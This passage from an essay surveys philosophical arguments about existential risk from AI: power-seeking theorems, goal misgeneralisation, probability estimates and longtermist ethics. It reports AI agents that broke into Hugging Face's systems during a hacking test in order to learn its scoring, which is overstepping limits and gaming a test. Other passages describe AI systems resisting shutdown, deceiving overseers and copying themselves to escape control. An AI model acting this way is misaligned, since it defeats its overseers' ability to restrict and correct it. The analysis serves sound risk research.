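To find out what "most" goals favour, they swap the rewards between the states and count how often each choice is best. Suppose Sia can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two other states, and cares only about where it ends up. The rewards for the three final states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six orders, and staying on in the other four. In general, the theorems show that a choice that leaves more options open tends to be best under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as one that leaves fewer.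 Since a system that is switched off has no options, most arrangements favour staying on.

Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. In the model, "power" means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so even an agent that wants to save whales will seek it. Turner and colleagues go further only by conjecturing that agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they offer little argument for this.

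He then shows how easily the result changes. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a group of ten harmless states that Sia can never leave, where it does things such as counting sheep. If two states remain outside Dreamland, the best state lies in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the reasoning that made Sia avoid shutdown, it should now choose Dreamland, and developers would have a simple way to make AI safe. If that seems absurd because Sia would regard all ten states as much the same, then counting states was a poor way to predict its choices in the original case too.

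Thorstad's last objection is to swapping the values assigned to outcomes. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the list of options, most ways of swapping his values among the outcomes favour a crime. This doesn't mean he nearly became a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and training doesn't assign an AI system's goals at random either.

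Defenders of the theorems can reply that they were meant to show only that some danger remains unless developers get the goals right, and that later versions cover trained agents. Thorstad lists a 2023 paper on trained agents by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, but it builds on the same model, and he expects many of his points to apply to such extensions. His criticism succeeds against using the theorems to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they still explain why a system with a fixed task might resist being switched off, even if nobody intended it to.

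### How an AI system gets its goals

A system like Sia would get its goals from training. In reinforcement learning, developers let the system attempt a task many times and adjust it after each attempt so that it earns more reward. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In reward misspecification, developers accidentally reward the wrong behaviour. Developers who wanted a system to win a boat race rewarded it for points in the game, so it steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing. In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well in training but has learned a goal that leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Another system learned to collect shields while monsters attacked it in a game, and kept collecting them in places without monsters. A company that wanted a helpful mathematical assistant could create Sia by a similar mistake, for example by rewarding the system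 for every correct digit of pi.

These examples show that misalignment happens, but not that it will be catastrophic. Thorstad points out that an AI system that cares slightly too much about whether humans drink green tea is also misaligned. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be dangerous enough to lead to catastrophe. A system might give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or it might care so much about something else that a large enough gain would outweigh it. Suppose Sia gives a value of 1 to each new digit and minus one billion to disempowering humanity. It would seize the world's computers if that let it calculate a trillion more digits, even though it counts the harm to people as very bad. If it stopped caring about digits after the first million, it would have no reason to seize them.

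Thorstad thinks such extreme errors are unlikely in systems built on language models. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing and shows a good understanding of morality, so it is less likely to take an instruction literally and ignore everything else people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad tried this idea on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, it refused to consider it and gave sensible moral reasons.

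But a system could understand what people want without acting on it, as a con artist does with his victims. Its answer about an imaginary case is also weak evidence of what it would do in a long task with a reward at the end. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at long tasks, which again raises the possibility that they reward the wrong thing.

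Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument still weakens the old picture of an AI that destroys the world because it misreads a simple wish. Their claim that language agents lower the risk is plausible if the alternative is a system that learns its goal only from points in a game. But they don't show how much lower the risk is, and it could still be too high to ignore.

### The Hugging Face incident

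Real incidents are a better test than hypothetical questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. AI agents have also gone beyond what their developers authorised in other recent cases.

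The incident supports the claim that developers can't reliably keep AI agents to the goals and limits they intend. The language models running the agents could probably have explained why breaking into another company's computers is wrong, so the incident also shows that such knowledge may do little to guarantee good behavior. It gives some support to instrumental convergence as well, because access to Hugging Face was useful for learning about the test, whether or not the agents valued it for its own sake.

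Someone who agrees with Thorstad can point out that the agents were in a test that rewarded hacking, so breaking in outside the permitted area was a smaller step for them than it would have been for, say, a translation program. The incident gives no sign that the agents aimed to control humanity or would have accepted unlimited harm for a better score, so it has almost no bearing on the claim about catastrophic goal pursuit. It also has little bearing on the orthogonality thesis, which concerns whether systems far more intelligent than these would revise their goals.

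### From harmful goals to catastrophe

A system with a harmful goal would also need enough power to achieve it. Bales and colleagues describe three ways AI could gain that power. One system might be far better than people at persuasion, finance or weapons design. Many less capable systems might work together, since software is easy to copy. Or people might hand over power voluntarily, as an army does when it lets AI control its drones.

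Thorstad reports that Adam Bales, in a separate paper, distinguishes three meanings of human "disempowerment" by AI and argues that many forms of it would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, if AI systems ran the economy but people could still vote to change how it was run, humanity would have lost some control and kept most of its potential.

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others object that people design AI systems and can choose not to build dangerous ones. A company would also lose money if its product caused a disaster. This is a good reason to expect developers to fix faults they can see, but it is less reassuring about faults that appear only after a system is in use, or that a company overlooks because a competitor is about to overtake it. Whether powerful AI would act against human interests therefore depends partly on how well institutions work, and philosophers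 have no special evidence about that.

Someone could accept every step as possible and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be about 41%. Philosophers who disagree moderately about each step can therefore disagree greatly about the conclusion.

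### Catastrophe through many smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which advanced AI causes a catastrophe directly and suddenly, from accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller AI-caused harms gradually weaken society until it can't recover. Accumulative risk doesn't require a superintelligence with hostile goals.

Suppose AI makes fraud and propaganda easy, so that people stop trusting banks, elections and the news, while hospitals and power grids come to depend on software that few people understand. None of this would be an existential catastrophe, but a war or financial crash that a country would once have survived might now cause a collapse. If civilisation faces ten severe shocks in a century and has a 99% chance of recovering from each, it has about a 90% chance of recovering from all ten. If the accumulated harms lower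 the chance for each shock to 95%, the chance of recovering from all ten falls to about 60%.

The objections of Gallow, Thorstad, and Müller and Cannon don't apply to this route, since it doesn't depend on what a superintelligent agent would want. A philosopher could accept all of them and still think AI poses a serious existential risk, but she would need to explain why the damage would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and the fall of governments, and gradual harms give people time to respond. But people may not respond if each harm seems too small to justify an expensive remedy, or if the companies that profit from AI are powerful enough to block one.

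To judge the decisive route, researchers need to know what goals very capable systems acquire and whether anyone could stop them, while for the accumulative route they need to know how quickly institutions repair the damage that AI does. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is relevant to both because it shows that agents can ignore their limits and adds to the harms that society has to absorb.

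## The probabilities philosophers have published

Philosophers' published estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence range from about one in five million to about two in three. These estimates don't all concern the same event or period.

Ord gave the best-known estimate in *The Precipice* (2020), a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. That was more than half of the one in six he gave for all existential risks combined. If the risk were the same every year, a one in ten chance over a century would correspond to about 5% over fifty years, so an estimate of 5% by 2070 may be about equal to Ord's despite looking half as large. But the risk from a technology still under development is unlikely to be so constant.

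Other published figures cover only part of the argument. Chalmers's estimate of somewhat above one-half, for example, is the probability that human-level AI will arrive before 2100, not of a catastrophe. Some philosophers refuse to give a number because they reject the question, as Dreyfus did in the 2012–13 poll. Many arguments, such as Gallow's, don't produce an overall number because they address only one step.

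### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave a probability for each premise of his argument, which concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the last column shows the product of the probabilities up to that point.

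| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
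| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot with that. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. He thought a world that had let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble but might still respond.

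Small changes to the premises' probabilities can together change the result a lot. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would give a result of 12%, and lowering each by ten points would give 1.8%. A ten-point increase has a larger effect when the starting probability is lower. Raising the second premise from 80% to 90% increases the result only to 5.8%, while raising the third from 40% to 50% increases it to 6.4%. When Carlsmith tried the lowest and highest values he found reasonable for every premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

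In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay on the statistics of such estimates, could find no published account of which premises had changed. Even if Carlsmith had become certain of the first, that powerful systems would be feasible by 2070, his other five figures would give only 7.9%. So if the new estimate still came from the six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about what happens once such systems are feasible.

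### Four philosophers on the same premises

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside readers to review a draft of the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Four of these reviewers are academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and David Thorstad. The table's columns follow the six premises above.

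| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Harder to make safe | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

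This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of philosophers' views on AI risk, because everyone judged the same six claims with the same definitions and deadline. None of the four thought a catastrophe likely. Three of them gave it a probability of at least 2%, far above the 0.1% at which many people would want society to act. Thorstad's figure is far below 0.1%.

Reviewers with similar overall estimates can disagree about the individual premises. Wallace's 2% is close to Tarsney's 3.5%, but nearly all of Wallace's optimism came from the first premise. He thought there was only a 10% chance that such systems would be feasible by 2070. If they were, his remaining answers imply a 17% chance of permanent disempowerment. The corresponding figures are 15% for Levinstein, 8% for Carlsmith and 6% for Tarsney. Wallace is therefore one of the most optimistic reviewers about the overall risk,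 but he would be about the most worried if he learned that the systems were feasible.

This matters more now than when Wallace wrote, because progress in AI has made the first premise easier to believe. If he raised his probability for that premise to Carlsmith's 65% and changed nothing else, his total would rise from about 2% to 11%. But he might well change his other estimates too. He suspected that nobody would learn how to build such systems without also learning a good deal about how their goals work, and he doubted that developers would instil goals by anything as crude as training data. Developers now shape the behaviour of AI agents largely through training. Wallace could reply that today's agents still lack the abilities Carlsmith described, or he could conclude that the third premise deserves more than 30%.

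Thorstad differs most from the others on the third and fifth premises. He gave one chance in a thousand that safe systems would be much harder to build, and one in two hundred that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. If we replace those two answers with Carlsmith's 40% for each and keep Thorstad's other four, his total rises about 32,000 times, from 0.00002% to 0.7%. These answers fit his objections. He thought the report lacked a positive argument for instrumental convergence, and he doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. His 20% for strong incentives was also well below the others' figures, and it looks harder to defend now that AI companies compete to sell agents that can plan and carry out long tasks.

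The three reviewers who gave a figure for the last premise all put it at 80% or more. Tarsney, who was the least sure, thought that in some of these scenarios humans should have handed power to the AI systems anyway. The reviewers disagree least about this premise, even though it depends on what makes a future valuable, which is a question philosophers study. Most of the difference between their totals comes from forecasts about engineering and institutions.

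Four reviewers are too few to represent the profession, and these four were invited rather than drawn at random. Open Philanthropy might have invited people it already knew to have views on the subject, whether worried or sceptical. Another reviewer, an economist, did not allow their review to be published. The reviews also come from different times. Carlsmith posted most of them in December 2021 but added Levinstein's, the most pessimistic of the four, in July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Events between those dates could explain some of the gap between Levinstein and the others.

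### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the question from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four survival stories, in each of which one of the two premises of the case for concern turns out to be false:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would lead to such systems.
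- Alignment: the systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems have dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They think each story faces a serious difficulty. Rapid progress and heavy investment count against a technical plateau. A worldwide ban would need the agreement of countries and companies that each stand to gain from breaking it. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources, and AI systems may resent, or at least resist, human plans to control them. Oversight has to work nearly perfectly for a very long time. Even if it had only a 0.01% chance of failing in any given year, the chance of at least one failure over three thousand years would be about 26%.

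To estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, all of which have to fail:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that the first failed) × P(alignment fails, given that both failed) × P(oversight fails, given that all three failed)

They compare this to tossing up to four coins. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. With fair coins, the chance of four tails is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. The table shows this case, which they call moderate optimism, and four others. Each percentage is a story's chance of success if the stories before it have failed.

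| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These people are imaginary, so the table doesn't show anyone's considered view. Cappelen and colleagues reject only the strong optimist's numbers, because they think no survival story deserves so much confidence. They argue that optimism requires strong assumptions. For example, someone who gives the two plateau stories a combined chance of 50% can keep P(doom) under 5% only by believing that alignment or oversight would work at least nine times out of ten.

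One story can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city. Because nothing terrible happens, no government bans further research, and a later system that can defeat the same technology destroys humanity. This is a good reason to estimate the chance of each story *given* that the others have failed, since multiplying four estimates made independently would miss such connections.

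Their 6.25% is not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. They look ahead a few thousand years and he looked ahead to 2070, so any risk that accumulates has far longer to do so in their model. They also define doom differently, as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. Their definition excludes a world that AI systems govern but in which people still run their own lives. Carlsmith would probably count such rule as disempowerment if it were permanent and nobody had chosen it.

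### Does multiplying premises give the wrong answer?

Both methods multiply several probabilities, so the result tends to shrink as steps are added. Critics call the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy. An author who splits a claim into ten steps and, out of modesty, gives none of them more than 80% will get an overall probability of at most 11%, whatever the claim is.

The multiplication itself is valid. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, however closely the two are connected. Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities, as do Cappelen and colleagues, so they don't assume that the steps are independent.

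But a correct formula needs correct inputs, and people may be bad at estimating them. To answer Carlsmith's fifth question, a reviewer has to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite every warning, and then estimate what would happen next. A reviewer who instead pictures today's world, with a normally functioning government, may answer 40% when the right conditional probability is 80%, which would halve the overall estimate.

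There is a hint of this in the reviews. Kokotajlo, the former philosophy student who later worked at OpenAI, also reviewed the report. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65% and said he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps. Multiplying their average answers gave a 19% chance that AI would escape control and cause a catastrophe if somebody invented AGI. When he asked them directly, the average was 23%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 30% and 39%.

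These gaps are modest, and part of them may come from how Bates calculated. He multiplied the group's averages instead of averaging each person's product, which gives a lower result if the same people are pessimistic about every step. Suppose one person answers 90% to each of two questions and another answers 10% to each. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but averaging their two products gives 41%. So the survey is consistent with some bias from multiplying, but not with enough to make a likely catastrophe look like a 5% risk.

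In response to this worry, Carlsmith redid his estimate with three premises and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). He conceded that this was a weak test because he already had the longer version in mind. He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He defended the method by arguing that a single direct estimate has the opposite fault, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

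Soares, who works at MIRI, raised a deeper objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low" and put the risk above 77%. In his view, survival requires many things to go right, so the probabilities of those things are the ones to multiply. Suppose humanity survives only if researchers learn how to align powerful systems, companies adopt the method, governments restrain anyone who doesn't, and nobody makes a serious mistake. If each has an even chance given the earlier ones, the same odds as in the moderate optimist's calculation, the chance of survival is 6.25% and the chance of catastrophe is nearly 94%.

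In the model of Cappelen and colleagues, one success is enough, whereas Soares's requires success at every step. Arithmetic can't show which model is right. The right one may lie between them, because a ban might save humanity by itself, while alignment might require several things at once. Anyone defending either number has to argue about that structure first, since two philosophers who give 50% at every step may still disagree about the overall risk.

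Bates argues that because most people are very unsure about each step, low-risk worlds are more common than the averages suggest. If two premises are each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, multiplying them gives possible totals of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The average is 25%, but the risk is 9% or less in three of the four cases. Using his survey data, Bates reached a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

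Bates's observation about typical worlds is correct if the uncertainties are independent. But it doesn't show that someone who gave 25% should have given less. A person who doesn't know which of the four worlds she is in should still say 25%, because a catastrophe is so likely in the one bad world. His argument is better taken as a reason to find out which world we are in, for instance by learning whether alignment is easy, as he recommends.

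### False precision

Carlsmith called his 5% unstable and wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He was also wary of his surroundings, since he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were in that circle because they worried about it. He gave numbers anyway, because a phrase such as "significant risk" is too vague for readers to disagree with usefully. The comparison with Wallace supports him, because if both had written only that the risk was real but modest, nobody could have seen that they disagreed about the first premise.

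A low estimate can also imply more confidence than its author intends. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter objected that a 5% chance of disaster by 2070 means being 95% confident that there will be none, which seemed to him an awful lot of confidence. The objection is much stronger against Thorstad's 0.00002%. If he allowed a 1% chance that his reasoning was mistaken and the risk was really Carlsmith's 5%, that possibility alone would contribute a risk of 0.05%, or 2,500 times his estimate.

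Thorstad would reject the supposition. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a blog post of December 2025, he criticises arguments that rest on giving a startling claim a probability such as 1% without new evidence for it. He thinks strong and initially implausible claims need support before they are given even a small probability. That objection is fair when there is no evidence for the claim. But the 1% here is the chance that one philosopher has misjudged a hard question, and there is some evidence that he has, because three other philosophers gave answers at least 100,000 times as high as his.

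*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that analysts also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This would distinguish between someone who gives a probability of 5% because she has studied the subject and found good reasons on both sides, and someone who gives 5% because he has no idea and it sounded cautious. New evidence should usually change the second person's estimate much more than the first's.

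Carlsmith's estimate can change tenfold with his mood. If other philosophers' estimates are similarly imprecise, the gap between Tarsney's 3.5% and Levinstein's 12% may not reflect any real disagreement. Thorstad's estimate differs from each of theirs by a factor of more than 100,000, which is too much for changes in mood to explain.

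## How much the risk should count against other concerns

Philosophers who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. Suppose two of them think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and both advise a foundation with a billion dollars. The foundation could prevent 200,000 deaths from malaria at $5,000 each, or it could pay for research that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, from 5% to 4.999%. One adviser counts only people alive today. She multiplies the reduction by eight billion, gets 80,000 lives and recommends the malaria programme. The other also counts everyone who could live later if humanity survives. If that is ten million billion people, the research saves 100 billion lives in expectation, half a million times as many as the malaria programme.

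### The longtermist argument

The adviser who recommends the research is a longtermist, someone who thinks that improving the far future is a key moral priority. His argument has five premises:

1. If humanity survives, vast numbers of people could live in the future.
2. A life matters just as much whenever someone lives it.
3. It is a loss if people who would have had good lives never exist.
4. People today can lower the risk of extinction, at least slightly.
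5. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.

The figure of ten million billion lives, or 10^16, comes from Bostrom. In a passage that Thorstad quotes, Bostrom treats it as conservative because it leaves out space colonisation and minds that run on computers. A billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years, would add up to that many lives over a billion years. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives:

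10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million

A philosopher can reject any of the premises about value without changing her estimate of the risk. She might deny that all lives count equally, for instance because she thinks people owe more to their own children than to strangers in the distant future. The premise about expected value suits consequentialists best, and only about three in ten philosophers in the PhilPapers survey chose consequentialism. Other philosophers also care about outcomes but may think duties to people alive now come first.

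### Thorstad on the size of the benefit

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk contain three mistakes, and that correcting them makes reducing the risk worth far less, perhaps little enough to threaten the case for prioritizing it. An earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), lists the mistakes as focusing on cumulative risk instead of period risk, ignoring background risk, and neglecting population dynamics.

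Bostrom's calculation is about cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any point in its future, rather than period risk, the chance that it dies out within a given time, such as this century. If humanity's chance of lasting another billion years rises by one in 100 million, it must end up at least that high. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the average risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. Research on AI today might make this century safer, but it is hard to see how it could make the next ten million centuries that safe.

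Background risk is the danger that remains whatever we do about the risk in question. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century. If it survives this one, it will survive four more on average. With eight billion lives per century, those five centuries contain 40 billion lives, so the foundation's research would save 400,000 lives in expectation instead of 100 billion. That is only twice as many as the malaria programme would save. Someone who thinks the future will remain very dangerous therefore has less reason to prioritise surviving the present danger.

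Bostrom's figure assumes that there will always be at least a billion people, but many countries now have birth rates too low to keep their populations stable. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, all future generations together would be only three times as large as the present one, or about 24 billion people.

Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. Settlements on other planets might protect humanity from any single disaster, and AI systems that do what people want might guard against other threats. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this century, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries, and the foundation's research would again save about 80 billion lives. Even with only a 1% chance that this is right, the research would save an expected 800 million lives.

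Thorstad would want evidence before giving the claim even a 1% chance of being true, since the risk would have to fall from 20% to 0.0001% and stay there for 100 million years. Longtermists could also object that he has found questionable assumptions about the facts, not mistakes in moral mathematics. That is a fair complaint about his title, but the estimates still depend on those assumptions. The size of the benefit depends on a forecast of risk in the distant future, and there is even less evidence about that risk than about the risk from AI this century.

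### Very small probabilities

Another objection is that maximizing expected value leads to absurd choices when tiny probabilities are multiplied by enormous benefits. Suppose a stranger promises to create 10^20 happy people if you hand over your wallet, and you think there is one chance in 10^15 that he can do it. The expected benefit is 100,000 happy lives, so the premise about expected value implies that you should hand it over. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and many of them take it to show that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

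The objection doesn't work well against people who think the risk from AI is a few per cent, as three of the four academic philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report did. For them, only the effect of a single project on the risk is tiny, and ignoring such small effects has bad results too. If a thousand projects would each lower the risk by one in 100,000, together they would lower it by a percentage point, which would save an expected 80 million lives even if we count only people alive today. A government that dismissed each project as too small to matter would lose the whole benefit.

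The objection is stronger for someone who accepts Thorstad's estimate of about one in five million. Removing a risk that small would save about 1,600 living people in expectation, so only a very large number of future people could justify spending billions on it. The case for a project also depends on how sure we are that it helps at all, since research meant to make AI safer could also make it more powerful. If a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only a fiftieth of that amount.

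### People who may never exist

The adviser who recommended malaria may think that merely possible people don't count. On this view, we should make people's lives go well, but nobody loses anything by never being born. Bostrom's 10^16 lives then don't count, however likely they are.

But extinction would also kill everyone alive. The foundation's research costs $12,500 per living person saved, compared with $5,000 per person saved from malaria. If better research could lower the risk by one percentage point for $100 billion, it would cost only $1,250 per person, and the same adviser should recommend it. So she can treat AI risk as a priority without being a longtermist if the risk is high enough and reducing it is cheap enough.

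Her view can also count against caution. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, and that delaying it by a year would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The delay would save eight million living people in expectation, but it would also lead to 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A longtermist would accept the delay because it also protects future generations. She and the longtermist could agree on every forecast about AI and still disagree about whether to slow it down.

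The view that possible people don't count has a well-known difficulty. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If we do nothing about climate change, most of the people who suffer from it in 2200 would never have existed under a better policy. Someone who ignores merely possible people then struggles to explain why we have wronged them. Many philosophers are unsure whether possible people count, and could give them a small weight. Even a weight of one in a thousand would make the research far better than work on malaria on Bostrom's figures, but it would make almost no difference if we assume a constant 20% risk.

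### The case for putting present harms first

Many people who work on the ethics of AI want governments to deal first with the harms it already causes. Employers and police can use it to watch people, biased software can turn down qualified applicants, and a few companies gain power over workers and public debate. Some of these critics think extinction is too unlikely or too uncertain to worry about. An opinion column in Mint, *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, argues that it makes more sense to worry about cybersecurity, privacy and human agency, and repeats the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This is mostly a disagreement about probability, since nobody would find that comparison apt if they accepted a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which the column reports as one Anthropic researcher's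 minimum estimate.

Other reasons for putting present harms first don't depend on how likely extinction is. If biased software denies a woman a loan, she has a complaint against the bank, and the bank can't answer it by saying that the money needed to fix the software would do more expected good elsewhere. Philosophers who think of AI ethics in terms of such complaints will reject the longtermist method of comparing expected good, whatever numbers go into it. They may also object to who makes the comparison, because the people whom AI already harms have little say if executives and their advisers decide which dangers matter.

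### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often add that talk of extinction makes present harms worse by drawing attention away from them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this distraction argument and two others. Most of its seven authors are philosophers at European universities, and one, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

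They find versions of the argument in a *Nature* editorial, in remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, and on Thorstad's blog, and they reconstruct it with two premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk leads investors to put more money into AI, technology executives to dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation, companies to steer discussion towards the future, and politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

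Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives were already powerful, and the tobacco and energy industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond to present harms when their reputation is at stake. In 2024, Google took an image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

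This evidence shows that present harms haven't disappeared from politics, but attention to them could have grown and still be smaller than it would have been without the debate about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also cite search trends and grants to AI ethics groups, which can't rule that out either. The critics can't show that the debate reduced attention to present harms, because nobody can observe how much attention those harms would have received without it.

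Another version of the argument is that companies warn of extinction to advertise their products or to distract people from plagiarism and water use. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without ties to large companies are just as worried, and that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings could still affect what else people discuss.

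A more constructive reply is that attention to existential risk doesn't always come at the expense of attention to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues argue for this view and add that regulating present harms may also lower existential risk. For example, a law that lets outside inspectors test AI systems before release could help them find both racial bias and a tendency to evade human control. The two concerns overlap more for anyone who worries about accumulative risk, because on that view present harms could contribute to a catastrophe.

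Swoboda and colleagues accept that work on extinction risk and work on present harms still compete to some extent. Removing biased material from training data may do a lot for fairness and nothing to prevent an AI takeover, and an inspector with one free day has to choose which problem to look for. Their reply therefore counts against the claim that talk of extinction must harm the victims of present AI, but it doesn't settle which problem should get additional money.

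### Human frailty and checkpoints

According to the argument from human frailty, AI threatens humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, and since we have reason to reduce these failings anyway, we needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks depend on human failings, but find the conclusion unconvincing. They reply that someone has to study how these failings could lead to disaster to know which ones matter most. And if any decision that contributes to a catastrophe counts as a failing, the argument amounts only to advice to avoid decisions that lead to catastrophe.

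The checkpoints argument is that people will have several chances to prevent an AI takeover. They can decide not to build a superintelligence, not to automate the whole economy, and not to give AI control of weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues think the chances that come after a superintelligence exists would help little, because it could deceive people, break into computer networks and copy itself. They see more promise in deciding not to build one, but doubt that developers would recognise the danger in time or agree to stop. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

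Their reply on the later checkpoints assumes a system with almost unlimited abilities. People might also meet systems that are dangerous but still bad at hiding, and learn from them before anything stronger exists. If progress is gradual, the checkpoints argument is therefore better than they suggest, though it still depends on people using the chances they get.

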